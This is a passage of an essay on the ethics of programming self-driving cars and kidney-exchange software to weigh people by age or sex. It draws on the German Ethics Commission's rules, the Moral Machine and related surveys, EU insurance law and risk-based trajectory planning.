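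The ruling is a serious obstacle to programming a car to minimise lost years of life. If passengers with minutes to live have the same right to life as anyone else, then so does an 80-year-old with nine years left. The ruling also counts against the first premise, because the court would not allow the state to kill a few innocent people even to save more people on the ground.

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which advised the German transport minister, thought that lawmakers should follow the ruling but that some counting of lives was still acceptable. A programmer doesn't know who will be in a future crash. If a program that minimises casualties lowers the risk to every road user equally, it is in everyone's interest beforehand, including those it will later kill. The commission compared this with compulsory vaccination, which may harm a few people whom nobody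 can identify in advance but lowers the risk of infection for all.

Suppose a car must hit either one pedestrian or a group of three, it kills everyone it hits, and you are equally likely to be any of the four. If the car chooses at random, your risk of death is 50%. If it always hits the lone pedestrian, your risk is 25%. All four people therefore have the same reason to prefer a car that counts lives, as long as they don't know where they will be standing.

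This reasoning does not carry over to the 30-year-old and the 80-year-old. The table uses the same invented figures as before.

| What the car does | Risk of death at 30 | Risk of death at 80 | Expected deaths | Expected years lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 5% | 15% | 0.20 | 3.85 |
| Minimises deaths | 10% | 0% | 0.10 | 5.0 |
| Minimises lost years | 0% | 30% | 0.30 | 2.7 |

Compared with choosing at random, minimising deaths doubles the younger person's risk, and minimising lost years doubles the older person's. Neither rule is in both people's interest, even before the crash. The same is true of choosing by sex, since always hitting the man raises his risk from 5% to 10% and lowers the woman's from 6.5% to zero.

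The third premise is therefore false for anyone who accepts counting lives because it benefits everyone in advance, since that reason doesn't support choosing people by age or sex. But someone who accepts counting simply because fewer deaths are better has the same reason to use any trait that predicts death.

### Problems with the equal-risk argument

Counting doesn't lower everyone's risk equally. Someone who always walks alone will more often be the single pedestrian than one of the three, and a car that counts lives may make them worse off. The benefits may roughly even out for most people, since someone who walks alone on Monday may take the bus on Tuesday. But they probably don't for everyone, and the commission required the risk to fall equally for "every single road user".

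The argument may also justify too much. Before anyone knows which plane hijackers will take, a person who both flies and works in a tall building might benefit from a law letting the air force shoot it down. The Ethics Commission says that cars are different because the programmer has to work from a forecast, without knowing who the victims will be. But the members of parliament who passed the Aviation Security Act didn't know that either, and by the time a car swerves, it has detected particular people. If equal risk in advance justifies the car's program, it is hard to see why it would never justify the law.

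Actual agreement might make a difference. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) covers Taurek's rescue case, in which islanders have bought a boat and have a policy for its use. If they agreed in advance to send it to the larger group, they have a claim on one another that strangers lack. Pedestrians have made no such agreement with a carmaker, though a public vote on the car's priorities would come closer to one.

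The commission did not fully apply its own argument. It refused to let lives be "offset", meaning that a car may not sacrifice one person and treat the survival of several others as a net gain. It classed every killing by an automated vehicle as wrong, even if the manufacturer had done everything reasonable and was not liable. It compared such a killing to a death caused by an airbag that inflates improperly.

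The members thought it seemed reasonable to require the action that kills the fewest people when several are already in imminent danger, but they reached no consensus and recommended further study. Lin's girl and grandmother are in this position, since both will die if the car stays on course. Swerving towards either would save the other without endangering anyone who was safe before. Even a rule to save as many people as possible would not determine which of the two to save, because one of them would die either way.

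### Whether age is different from sex

The equal-risk argument gives more support to weighing by age if people consider their whole lives. Suppose the same person faces the invented crash once at 30 and once at 80. Their chance of dying in one of the two crashes is about 19% if the car chooses at random, 10% if it minimises deaths, and 30% if it minimises lost years, though under that last rule they can die only at 80. Someone who wanted the best chance of never dying in a crash would have the car minimise deaths, and someone who wanted the longest life would have it minimise lost years. Either rule would treat everyone who reached 80 alike.

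Weighing lives by sex has no comparable defence, because very few people live part of their lives as a man and part as a woman. If cars always hit the man, most men would never benefit from that rule at another time of life.

The defence of weighing lives by age still has gaps. If a country adopted the rule of minimising lost years, people already 80 would bear the extra risk without having had the protection at 30. Under the rule of minimising deaths, people would lose out if they bore the extra risk at 30 and died of something else at 50.

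A different defence of using age is the fair-innings argument. On this view, everyone has a claim to a reasonable span of life, perhaps 70 years, and a person who has already had it should have lower priority than one who has not. A 20-year-old and a 40-year-old would have equal claims because neither has reached 70, whereas a car that minimised lost years would favour the 20-year-old if their risks were equal.

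In *The Value of Life* (1985), the philosopher John Harris raised a strong objection to the argument. People who want to go on living all stand to lose the same thing, the rest of their lives, and an 80-year-old may value hers as much as anyone. Harris allowed that a death in old age is a misfortune, while an early death is also a tragedy. That seems right about how people mourn, but it is a weak basis for deciding whom a car should hit. A cut-off at 70 is also hard to defend, since a person of 71 would lose a claim that a person of 69 still has.

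The fair-innings argument can also lead to weighing lives by sex. Women live longer than men on average, so if fairness requires an equal span of life, men might have the stronger claim to protection. The health economists Aki Tsuchiya and Alan Williams discussed this in a 2005 article on whether men were being treated inequitably. Minimising lost years would instead favour women, because a woman of 30 can expect to live longer than a man of 30. Anyone who weighs lives by age on these grounds therefore needs a further reason not to weigh them by sex. The best available reason is that everyone can expect to be both young and old at some point, but nobody has the life expectancy of each sex in turn.

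Deborah Hellman argues in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people by treating them as having lower moral status. Whether it does so depends on history and social context as well as on the trait. On this account, programming a car to protect older people because they break bones more easily probably does not demean them, but programming it to steer towards them because they have fewer years left comes much closer to doing so. Sparing women is a less clear case, because some people would see it as sensible protection and others as an expression of the old idea that women are weak.

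Benjamin Eidelson argues in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) that the basic wrong in discrimination is a failure to respect people, either by giving their interests too little weight or by ignoring their ability to shape their own lives. Predicting a fracture from someone's age doesn't seem disrespectful in either way. Giving an 80-year-old's death less weight might be, but people who count years of life will say that they respect her equally and are only recognising that she has less to lose. Eidelson's account clarifies this disagreement about what equal respect requires but doesn't settle it.

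On both accounts, using someone's age or sex to predict harm is less troubling than using it to measure their worth. But even a respectful prediction can put someone in greater danger, as when the car hits the 30-year-old because he is more likely to survive.

### Slowing down near children

A car that slows down when it detects a child takes age into account, but few people would object. Children may run into the road without looking, and a slower car has more time to stop. Slowing down delays the passengers by a few seconds and, if the cars behind keep their distance, doesn't put anyone else in much greater danger, whereas a car that chooses between two people protects one by endangering the other.

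The same reasoning supports slowing down for old people. By Monfort and Mueller's formula, a car would have to slow from 40 to about 24 km/h for an 80-year-old to face the same risk of serious injury as a 30-year-old faces at 40 km/h. That would cause real delays on a busy road, but people already accept such delays near schools.

A blanket objection to using age would forbid some of its best uses, such as detecting children so that a car can brake for them. The German commission's ban on personal features avoids this problem because it applies only to unavoidable accidents. A carmaker could later use the same detector to choose whom to hit, but this worry is causal, since supporting braking for children gives no reason for that later use.

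### Steering towards the cyclist with a helmet

Suppose a car must hit one of two cyclists, and only one is wearing a helmet. If the crash would have a 10% chance of killing the cyclist with the helmet and a 30% chance of killing the one without, a car that minimises deaths will hit the one with the helmet.

Lin's worry that such a car would discourage helmets is partly right. If both cyclists wear helmets, the car chooses at random and each has a 5% risk of death. A cyclist who takes theirs off cuts their own risk to zero, because the car will hit the other one. But if neither wears a helmet, each has a 15% risk, and a cyclist who puts one on lowers their own risk to 10%. When the car has to choose, riding without a helmet is safer only if more than half of the other cyclists wear one.

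Most bicycle crashes would not involve a car choosing between two riders. In an ordinary crash, a helmet would lower the risk from 30% to 10%. Even if everyone else wore a helmet, a cyclist would be safer without one only if more than 80% of their crashes involved a car making such a choice. The incentive to ride without a helmet is therefore tiny in practice, though news reports about cars that target helmeted riders might still discourage some people from wearing one.

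Lin's other complaint, that the car penalises people for being careful, is harder to dismiss. Steering towards the cyclist without a helmet would be no better, since going without one hardly justifies a 30% risk of death. A helmet is not a protected trait like age or sex, but steering by it has the same effect on risk. The careful cyclist's risk of death is 10%, double the 5% it would be if the car chose at random.

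Anyone who rejects choosing by age because it raises one person's risk to protect another should therefore also reject choosing by helmet use. The car could still choose by the number of cyclists on each side and how fast it would hit them. In the invented case, ignoring helmets leads to an average of one extra death in every ten such crashes.

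## What people say a machine should take into account

Surveys can suggest whether the public would resist machines that prioritise people by age or sex, but they can't settle whether doing so is right. Some researchers also want to set a machine's priorities by asking people whom it should favour and turning their answers into weights.

### The Moral Machine

The largest survey of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people. Each scene showed a self-driving car whose brakes had failed, and the user had to choose which of two groups it would kill.

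The groups could differ in whether they were humans or pets, how many they were, and their age, sex, fitness and social status. The scenes also varied in whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the car had to swerve. A computer mixed these nine factors at random, so the researchers could average over the other eight and calculate how much each one changed people's choices. This technique is called conjoint analysis. For age, the weight is:

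P(a group is spared, if it is the younger one) − P(a group is spared, if it is the older one)

The weight for age was 0.49, so users spared the younger group about 75% of the time and the older group about 25%. Sparing the young was one of the three strongest preferences, along with sparing humans over pets and more people over fewer. Sex ranked seventh of the nine factors. Awad and colleagues call the preference for sparing women weak, though it appeared in nearly all countries.

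Very different opinions could produce a weight of about 0.49. Perhaps nearly everyone leaned towards sparing the young but sometimes let another factor decide. But the weight would have been 0.50 if half of the users had always spared the younger group and the other half had ignored age.

Everyone the car hit in these scenes was certain to die, so a user who spared the younger group must have had a reason other than how easily older people break bones, such as the years of life the young would lose. A programmer can learn something from the weight for age about how people value deaths, but nothing about whether they would let a car use age to predict injuries.

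The users chose to visit the website, and most were men in their 20s or 30s who had been to college. This may not have affected the results much. When Awad and colleagues adjusted the American answers to match the country's population, every preference kept its direction and rank except the weak one between pedestrians and passengers. Differences between countries were larger. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and much stronger in Latin America.

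### Letting people choose equal treatment

The website never let users say that the car should ignore a feature, such as a person's sex. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested how much this mattered with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, recruited to roughly match each country's population. Half had to choose, for example, whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The other half could also say that cars should treat men and women equally.

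When people had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% saved women, but when they could choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did. A forced choice counts someone who barely leans one way the same as someone who feels strongly, so the first figure does not show how strongly people favour women. About 80% also chose equal treatment for children and the elderly. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

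In another of their experiments, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One used only structural features, such as the number of people at risk, and the other also used personal features such as age, sex and status. 89.9% chose the car that ignored personal features.

In their reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine researchers objected to the wording of the answer options. The first two mentioned killing, but the third, "treat equally", did not, which made it more attractive. The researchers pointed out that it could just as accurately have been worded "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people".

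Bigman and Gray had already given 843 Americans a less flattering description of equal treatment, in which the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment fell by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions, and 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it. But 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore sex. The wording clearly affects the answers, but it can't account for the result for sex.

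The Moral Machine researchers also had unpublished data. After 13 scenes, users could open a page with a slider for each of the nine factors. The age slider ran from a baby to an elderly person, and the middle meant equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, equality was the most common answer for sex, fitness and social status, but not for age, where people clearly favoured the young.

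The sliders are also flawed, because each one started at an estimate of the user's preference based on their earlier choices, and some people may have left it near there. But the pattern was the same among people who had moved the relevant slider.

### Why age and sex need separate answers

Both research teams found that most people choose equal treatment of men and women when they have that option. The teams' findings on age differ, perhaps partly because the sliders let people express a mild preference. Someone who thinks age should count a little can move a slider slightly towards the baby. In Bigman and Gray's question, the same person must either choose equal treatment or agree to kill the elderly to save children, and may well choose equal treatment.

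Public support for a rule like the German commission's, which forbids cars to use either trait, is therefore solid for sex but uncertain for age. Awad and colleagues expect a strong backlash the first time a self-driving car sacrifices a child under such a rule. Surveys about imaginary deaths cannot confirm this prediction about how people would react to a real one.

These results also count against the idea that accepting age as a factor in a machine's decisions leads people to accept sex as one. Many of the people who moved the age slider towards the baby must have left men and women equal, so they already distinguished between the two factors. But they answered before any car made such choices. Volokh's account of laws and attitudes allows that a law letting cars favour children could change what people think machines are entitled to consider. Their answers about sex might then change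 too.

The results on social status are a reason not to rely on people's choices alone. In the scenes, users tended to spare executives over homeless people, yet on the sliders they most often wanted the two treated equally. A program that learned only from the scenes would learn a preference that many of the same users would reject if they saw it written down.

### Whether people want machines to decide at all

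All these surveys ask how a machine should choose, which assumes that it will. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray asked whether people want a machine to choose at all. In their first study, they told some of about 240 Americans and Canadians that a human driver would make the life-and-death decisions in a new car, and told the rest that a computer program would. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the acceptability of the human's role at 4.33 and the program's at 2.80.

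Bigman and Gray found the same reluctance to let machines make parole, medical and military decisions. It persisted even when participants knew that the machine's decision had turned out well, so people weren't simply expecting machines to make mistakes. They seem to object partly because they think machines can't fully think or feel. But describing a machine as more capable of feeling did not make its decisions more acceptable. People were more accepting when the machine only gave advice, or when its expertise was stressed and its advantage over people was very obvious.

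This reluctance could slow the slide from one use of machines to the next, since each new use would meet some opposition. But it may not slow it much, because a rating of 2.80 is just below the middle of the scale, and the typical participant was closer to undecided than to outraged. People also mind machines less when they only give advice, so a hospital could introduce a machine as an adviser and give it more authority later, when staff were used to it.

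People may sometimes judge a machine more leniently than a human. *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* discusses a finding by the psychologist Laakasuo that people may find it more acceptable for a robot than for a human to disobey orders for the sake of a patient's autonomy.

### Turning opinions into weights

Kidney exchanges show how a survey could become a rule. Someone who needs a kidney may have a friend who is willing to donate but medically incompatible. An exchange looks for another pair in the same position, so each donor can give to the other's patient, and sometimes it links three or more pairs. Finding the best set of swaps in a large pool is too hard by hand, so exchanges use software. A committee chooses the weights that the software uses to give some patients priority, and often doesn't explain them well.

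Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried to derive the weights from public opinion instead. They first asked 100 people online which features a policy on allocating kidneys morally ought and ought not to consider. Eighty answers said the policy should consider age, though the instructions had used age as an example. The next most common answers were health problems linked to behaviour such as drinking (53) and other health problems (44).

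The researchers then described eight imaginary patients. Each was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problem. A second group of 289 people saw all 28 possible pairs and chose which patient in each pair should get the kidney.

To turn these 8,092 choices into weights, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each comparison as a contest between two players. Every patient gets a score p, and the chance that a participant prefers patient i to patient j is:

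P(i over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

A computer finds the scores that fit the choices best, with the most popular patient's score set to 1. The scores, rounded to three decimal places, were:

| Age | Drinking | Other health | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | Healthy | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | Frequent | Healthy | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | Healthy | 0.070 |
| 30 | Frequent | Cancer in remission | 0.036 |
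| 70 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | Frequent | Healthy | 0.011 |
| 70 | Frequent | Cancer in remission | 0.003 |

Age mattered most. Making the top patient 70 instead of 30 lowers the score more than making them a heavy drinker or giving them a history of cancer. By the formula, about 93% of participants would choose the 30-year-old over the 70-year-old if both were otherwise healthy and rarely drank. But about two thirds would give the kidney to a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank over a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer.

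Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties. Their program first finds the largest number of patients who can get a kidney, then chooses the set of that size with the highest total score. They had never asked anyone to compare, say, two younger patients with three older ones, so they thought it would be wrong to let the scores decide how many people to save.

Using the scores to break ties made a large difference in simulations of five years of matching. Without the scores, the program matched about 62% of every type of patient. With them, it matched the most popular type nearly twice as often as the least popular, while the overall share stayed about the same. Nearly all of the change affected pairs who were already hard to match, in which the patient had blood type O or the donor had type AB.

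The program also turned slight preferences into firm ones. When the researchers replaced the scores with numbers from 1 to 0.993 in the same order, the matches barely changed. For example, the formula suggests that participants would choose a healthy 30-year-old heavy drinker over a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks about 60% of the time. If the two were competing for the last place in otherwise identical sets, the program would choose the 30-year-old every time. Similarly, about three quarters of the choices in the Moral Machine favoured the younger group, but a self-driving car that followed the majority would favour that group in every crash where nothing else differed.

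### How easily the rule could grow

The condition that the program must save as many people as possible is an example of a barrier built at the first step. It is useful because, if the program simply added up scores, one patient from the top row of the table would outweigh more than 300 from the bottom row. The scores reflect how often people chose one patient over another, and Freedman and colleagues warn that a score more than four times as high doesn't make saving that patient four times as important. But the barrier is a single line of mathematics in the program, and someone who took the scores for measures of importance could easily remove it.

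Freedman and colleagues considered a feature only if more people wanted a policy to use it than wanted to forbid it. Criminal record passed this test by 9 to 4 and contribution to society by 7 to 3. The researchers excluded both only because few people had mentioned them. Asking the public which features are acceptable therefore won't necessarily keep social worth out of the program, although most participants did reject using race.

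Later research has used longer lists. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), participants compared patients on eight features, including their number of past violent crimes and how many hours a week they could be expected to work after the transplant. The list leaves out age but includes the number of years a patient would gain from the transplant, which can act as a proxy for age. These experiments show that adding a feature takes little technical effort once the method exists, but the patients were imaginary, so the results don't show that hospitals are moving in this direction.

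Freedman and colleagues did not want anyone to use their weights in a real exchange. They said that doctors, patients, donors and others would have to help set the weights. They also said that participants should have had expert advice, for example on the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. They found no fundamental technical obstacle to building such a system, so people have to decide whether to build one.

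### Answers that change

A survey is a poor guide if the same people would answer differently next week. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) asked participants which patient should get a kidney, in ten sessions over two weeks. Some participants changed their answers even though the patients' relevant features stayed the same and only the order of presentation changed. The later experiment with eight features also repeated its questions, over as many as five sessions.

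In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should matter when the interviewer asked for their reasons. A third participant changed their view of working hours after starting to see them as a sign of the patient's quality of life after the transplant. Others wanted more information and said it might change their decision.

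People change their answers for different reasons. Someone who has thought about the reasons for an answer may have reached a better one, while someone who was tired or clicked carelessly has learned nothing. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't distinguish between these cases. It would also give two patients the same scores whether 10% of people firmly preferred the less popular one or everyone wavered and chose that patient one time in ten, even though the program overrides a minority's view only in the first case.

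People might respond to this by asking participants to discuss the cases and explain their answers before anyone turns those answers into weights. That would take far longer than the few minutes most people spent on the kidney survey, so it would probably mean asking fewer people.

### From public preference to policy

The argument for programming a machine according to a survey can be set out in three steps:

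1. Most people say that a machine should favour a certain group.
2. Their answers reflect what they really want the machine to do.
3. A machine should do what most people want.

The argument's first two steps are weak when applied to age. Whether most people want cars to favour the young depends on how researchers ask, and the kidney studies give reason to doubt that quick answers are settled opinions. Most people want cars to treat men and women equally, so the argument would lead to a car that ignores sex.

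The third step would be doubtful even if the surveys were perfect. Bigman and Gray imagine a version of the Moral Machine that forces people to choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might reveal a racial bias, but hardly anyone would conclude that cars should act on it. A supporter of the third step could reply, probably correctly, that people would reject such a car if asked directly, but a minority's protection would then depend on the majority's goodwill. Someone who would refuse to build a racist car whatever the public wanted already thinks some preferences shouldn't count.

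In *The Immoral Machine*, Harris (2019) rejects the inference from what people prefer to what is morally permitted. As he describes the argument, its proponents find out what the public prefers, present this to owners and manufacturers as the best solution, treat public agreement as moral permission, and conclude that cars may be programmed to condemn people outside them to save those inside. He thinks the Moral Machine experiment fails at every stage.

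*Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) objects to the content of the preferences, which include favouring fit people over large ones and the rich over the homeless. Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) conclude in a letter to *Nature* that the 'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking.

Harris's description is not quite fair to the researchers, who never claimed that public agreement makes a choice right. They wrote that policymakers need not follow public opinion and should not treat the data as the final word. In a footnote to their supplementary material, they wrote, "We do not endorse the valuation of any humans above others". The objection still applies to anyone who would use their weights in a car. It also applies to some extent to their suggestion that the preference for sparing the young could be a building block for machine ethics, since a preference's popularity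 is no reason to build on it.

Their main, more practical argument was that people who dislike how self-driving cars make decisions may refuse to buy them or share the road with them, and society would then lose whatever safety the cars could bring. This is a good reason to find out what people would tolerate, whether or not the majority is right. But it gives little support to ranking people, because 89.9% of participants in Bigman and Gray's experiment preferred the car that ignored personal features.

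Following local opinion would create a further problem. Awad and colleagues found that users in more unequal countries more strongly preferred to spare people of high status. A carmaker that adjusted its software to each market would therefore give the homeless the least protection in the most unequal countries.

Public opinion has a better claim to decide between options that are acceptable on other grounds. Somebody has to set the priorities in a kidney exchange, and a committee that doesn't explain its weights is not obviously a better judge than the public. Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, proposes a more demanding way to use people's views, which extends reflective equilibrium to a whole society. Reflective equilibrium means adjusting general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. On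 this approach, people would test a popular preference for younger patients against principles of fairness, and could still reject it. A preference for executives over the homeless would probably fail that test, however popular it was.

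## Rules that forbid a machine to use age or sex

Germany had a rule against ranking road users by age or sex before it allowed driverless cars in ordinary traffic. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published 20 rules in 2017, and rules 8 and 9 deal with crashes in which someone will be hurt whatever the car does.

Rule 8 covers what the commission calls genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one human life and another. The commission thought that nobody could program a car to settle these in a way beyond ethical question, because too much depends on the particular situation. Its reasoning is partly legal. A German driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several others acts unlawfully, but a court may decide afterwards that the driver was not to blame. The court can consider what the driver saw and how much time there was, while a programmer has to decide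 without knowing either. It is also hard to turn a court's leniency towards one panicking driver into an instruction for every car of the same model.

The commission's members also cared about who makes the decision. They imagined a driver on a hillside road who comes upon several children playing. In an ordinary car, the driver decides whether to risk dying by going over the cliff to avoid them. In a highly automated car, a programmer has already made that choice, which the commission found troubling even if the choice was correct. Like Weizenbaum's, this objection is to delegation itself and doesn't depend on what it might lead to later.

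In an unavoidable accident, Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender and physical or mental constitution. It also contains the commission's ban on offsetting and its tentative approval of programming that reduces the number of injuries. Under the same rule, people who take part in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who have no part in it. A car would presumably not be allowed to mount the pavement and hit a passer-by to save its passengers, regardless of anyone's age.

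The commission included physical constitution in its ban, which ruled out predictions of harm as well as judgements of worth. A car may not choose to hit the 30-year-old because he is more likely to survive, or the 80-year-old because she has fewer years left. The ban can increase expected deaths. In the earlier invented example, a car that chose at random between the two people caused twice as many expected deaths as one that used age to minimise deaths. Most of the people in Bigman and Gray's experiments who preferred cars to ignore personal features were probably not thinking about these extra deaths.

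The ban also leaves a programmer to decide how the car chooses whom to hit. In the case of Lin's girl and grandmother, a car that follows rule 9 can still compare how fast it would hit each of them, or choose at random. According to rule 8, any method will be open to objection. In rule 5, the commission says it would prefer manufacturers to prevent such situations through defensive driving, better sensors and brakes, and limits on where the cars may go.

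### From advice to law

The German government's bill on autonomous driving, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), turned part of rule 9 into a technical requirement. A driverless car must have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the car can't avoid endangering one life or another, the system may not give those lives different weight based on personal features. The government's explanatory notes credit the ethics commission and repeat its examples of age, sex and constitution. Parliament passed an amended bill that kept this ban, and a later Bundestag paper dates the law to 12 July 2021.

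The accident-avoidance clause doesn't mention offsetting. It forbids "further" weighting by personal features, which seems to leave room for counting how many people are in danger. The law is clearer about age and sex than about numbers, but according to the explanatory notes, the constitution may limit such counting.

Enforcement depends heavily on the manufacturer, who must give the Federal Motor Transport Authority a binding declaration that the car meets the requirements. According to the explanatory notes, this declaration will suffice for a transitional period where the authority cannot yet test a requirement. The bill also lists 13 kinds of data that the car's keeper must store, including after accidents and near misses. They include the car's speed, position and software version, but not how the car classified the people it might hit. An investigator could learn from the data that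 a car had swerved left, but not whether it did so because the person on the right was a child.

Under the law's implementing regulation, reproduced by Verkehrslexikon, manufacturers submit a functional description of the car and a catalogue of test scenarios to the authority, which may also demand more information. An honest functional description ought to include a written rule that used age, but it might not include a preference in a neural network's learned weights.

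Since Germany's ban, the EU has also forbidden weighting by personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable. The rule is in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which sets technical requirements for fully automated vehicles. European lawmakers have so far prohibited ranking people before any manufacturer was selling vehicles that did it, whereas a consistency argument would predict that rules would move from counting people towards ranking them.

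Britain has started from a more general standard. Self-driving vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, according to the government's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The paper explains that officials will use a set of safety principles to decide whether a vehicle may use public roads. The government has proposed ten principles under the Automated Vehicles Act, which received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024, according to the law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The British Insurance Brokers' Association lists their themes as vehicle control, hazard perception, traffic rules, interaction with other road users and adapting to road conditions (BIBA, 2026). The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the final statement should go before Parliament next year.

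A standard based on careful human drivers is useful for deciding how fast a car should pass a school. It gives little guidance on Lin's case, because careful drivers don't agree on whom to hit and very few ever find out what they would do.

### Banning sex but allowing age

European insurance law treats age and sex differently. A 2004 EU directive required insurers to stop charging men and women different premiums, but let member states allow the difference where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium used this exception for life insurance. The consumer association Test-Achats challenged the Belgian law, and in 2011 the EU Court of Justice struck down the exception, effective 21 December 2012.

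The court objected to the exception because it had no time limit, which worked against the directive's purpose of equal treatment. The court did not deny that men and women have different risks. Insurers had to stop using sex to set premiums, but could go on charging a 20-year-old driver more than a 50-year-old.

Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advised the court, had pointed out that a person's sex, unlike their age, doesn't naturally change. This is close to the whole-life argument for treating age differently, since a young driver who pays more today can expect to pay less at 50.

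The line between age and sex has lasted almost 14 years, which is good evidence against the claim that permission to use age must lead to permission to use sex. In this case, the pressure for consistency ended the use of sex. But the line depends partly on lawmakers' choices. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on both age and sex, but the court could rely on a directive about sex in insurance, and no equivalent directive covered age. If lawmakers passed one, or repealed the directive on sex, the line would move.

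Insurance premiums are also a fairly easy test, because an overcharged customer can get the money back and nobody has to die for another customer to pay less. The ruling shows that a legal system can treat the traits differently for a long time, but it is weaker evidence of what a regulator would do after a car had killed a child.

After the ban, premiums could still depend on things connected with sex. In guidelines issued after the ruling, the European Commission said that insurers could still charge more for cars with large engines, even though men tend to drive them. Stephen McDonald, an economist at Newcastle University, later found signs in British insurance quotes that young drivers in mostly male jobs were paying relatively more than before. A person's job may affect how they drive, so this doesn't prove that insurers were avoiding the rule. But it shows how a partial ban can stay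 in force while proxies for the forbidden trait reproduce some of its effect on prices.

### Whether a car ever has to choose

Some critics think all these rules address a situation that will hardly ever occur. Roff (2018) argues in *The folly of trolleys* that a self-driving car makes a long series of small decisions without knowing exactly what is around it or what will happen next, and never faces the single, clear choice that philosophers describe.

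She expects such cars to rely on a mathematical model called a partially observable Markov decision process. The car can't see the true state of the road, so it keeps a belief, which is a set of probabilities for the states the road might be in. It updates this belief with each new observation and chooses the action with the best expected result, counting later rewards and costs as well as immediate ones. For a single step, the calculation is:

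expected cost of an action = sum over possible states of (probability of the state × cost of the action in that state)

Suppose a car detects a shape beside a parked van and estimates a 2% probability that it is someone about to run out. The programmers have set the penalty for hitting a person at 1,000 and the penalty for slowing down at 1. If carrying on would hit anyone who ran out, the expected penalty for carrying on is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. This is greater than 1, so the car slows down, without comparing the value of different people's lives.

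Roff adds that a learning system would need hundreds or thousands of practice runs to learn what to do in a dilemma, and that its trainers would first have to tell it which answer was right. Since people don't agree on the right answer, she thinks trying to train a car on such cases is a mistake.

Johannes Himmelreich makes a related argument in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018). Real dilemmas are rare, he argues, because the car must be unable to stop in time but still able to steer accurately towards one person or another. He thinks philosophers should pay more attention to ordinary situations, such as a left turn across traffic or a pedestrian crossing with a poor view. Each involves a small risk, but a fleet of cars will handle it the same way many times a day.

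The objection works against anyone who treats the girl and the grandmother as a typical problem in car design, but it doesn't show that designers can ignore the case. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, agrees that researchers are wrong to use such dilemmas to test whether a machine is ethical. But he accepts that a car needs some response to any dilemma that could occur, however rare. Rare dilemmas are also harder to prepare for, because a system that learns from examples will have few crashes to learn from. LaCroix points out that the software of the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 didn't account for pedestrians who cross the road outside a crosswalk.

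Roff also concedes that engineers choose the costs and rewards, and have to decide which goals take priority when they conflict. Those choices could rank people even if the car never had to choose between two of them. If programmers set the cost of hitting a child at 1,000 and the cost of hitting an old person at 40, the car in the example would slow down for a child but not for an old person, because 0.02 × 40 is only 0.8. It would treat old people as less important on every street. Rule 9 applies only to unavoidable accidents, so it wouldn't obviously forbid this.

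### Sharing risk through speed and distance

When a car overtakes a cyclist, its position on the road affects how risk is shared out, because moving further from the cyclist takes it closer to oncoming traffic. Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp of the Technical University of Munich designed software that openly decides how to share out this risk, and described it in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2023).

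The software generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each would create for everyone nearby. Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The harm estimate depends on factors such as speed, mass and angle of impact, and on whether a vehicle protects the person. The software then scores the paths by several principles. It favors paths that keep total risk low, keep differences between people's risks small, and give priority to whoever is worst off. It also takes into account who is responsible for the danger, and sets a maximum acceptable risk.

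An invented example with three of these principles shows how they can conflict. The risks are in expected serious injuries per million manoeuvres.

| Manoeuvre | Cyclist's risk | Oncoming driver's risk | Total | Difference | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake close to the cyclist | 6 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Overtake with a wide gap | 3 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Wait behind the cyclist | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

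If the car has to overtake, minimising total risk favours the close pass, while the other two principles favour the wide one. With equal weights, the last three columns add up to 18 points for the close pass, 15 for the wide one and 6 for waiting. Waiting is the safest choice in every column, but it takes longer. The car waits if the delay counts for fewer than nine points and overtakes with a wide gap if it counts for more.

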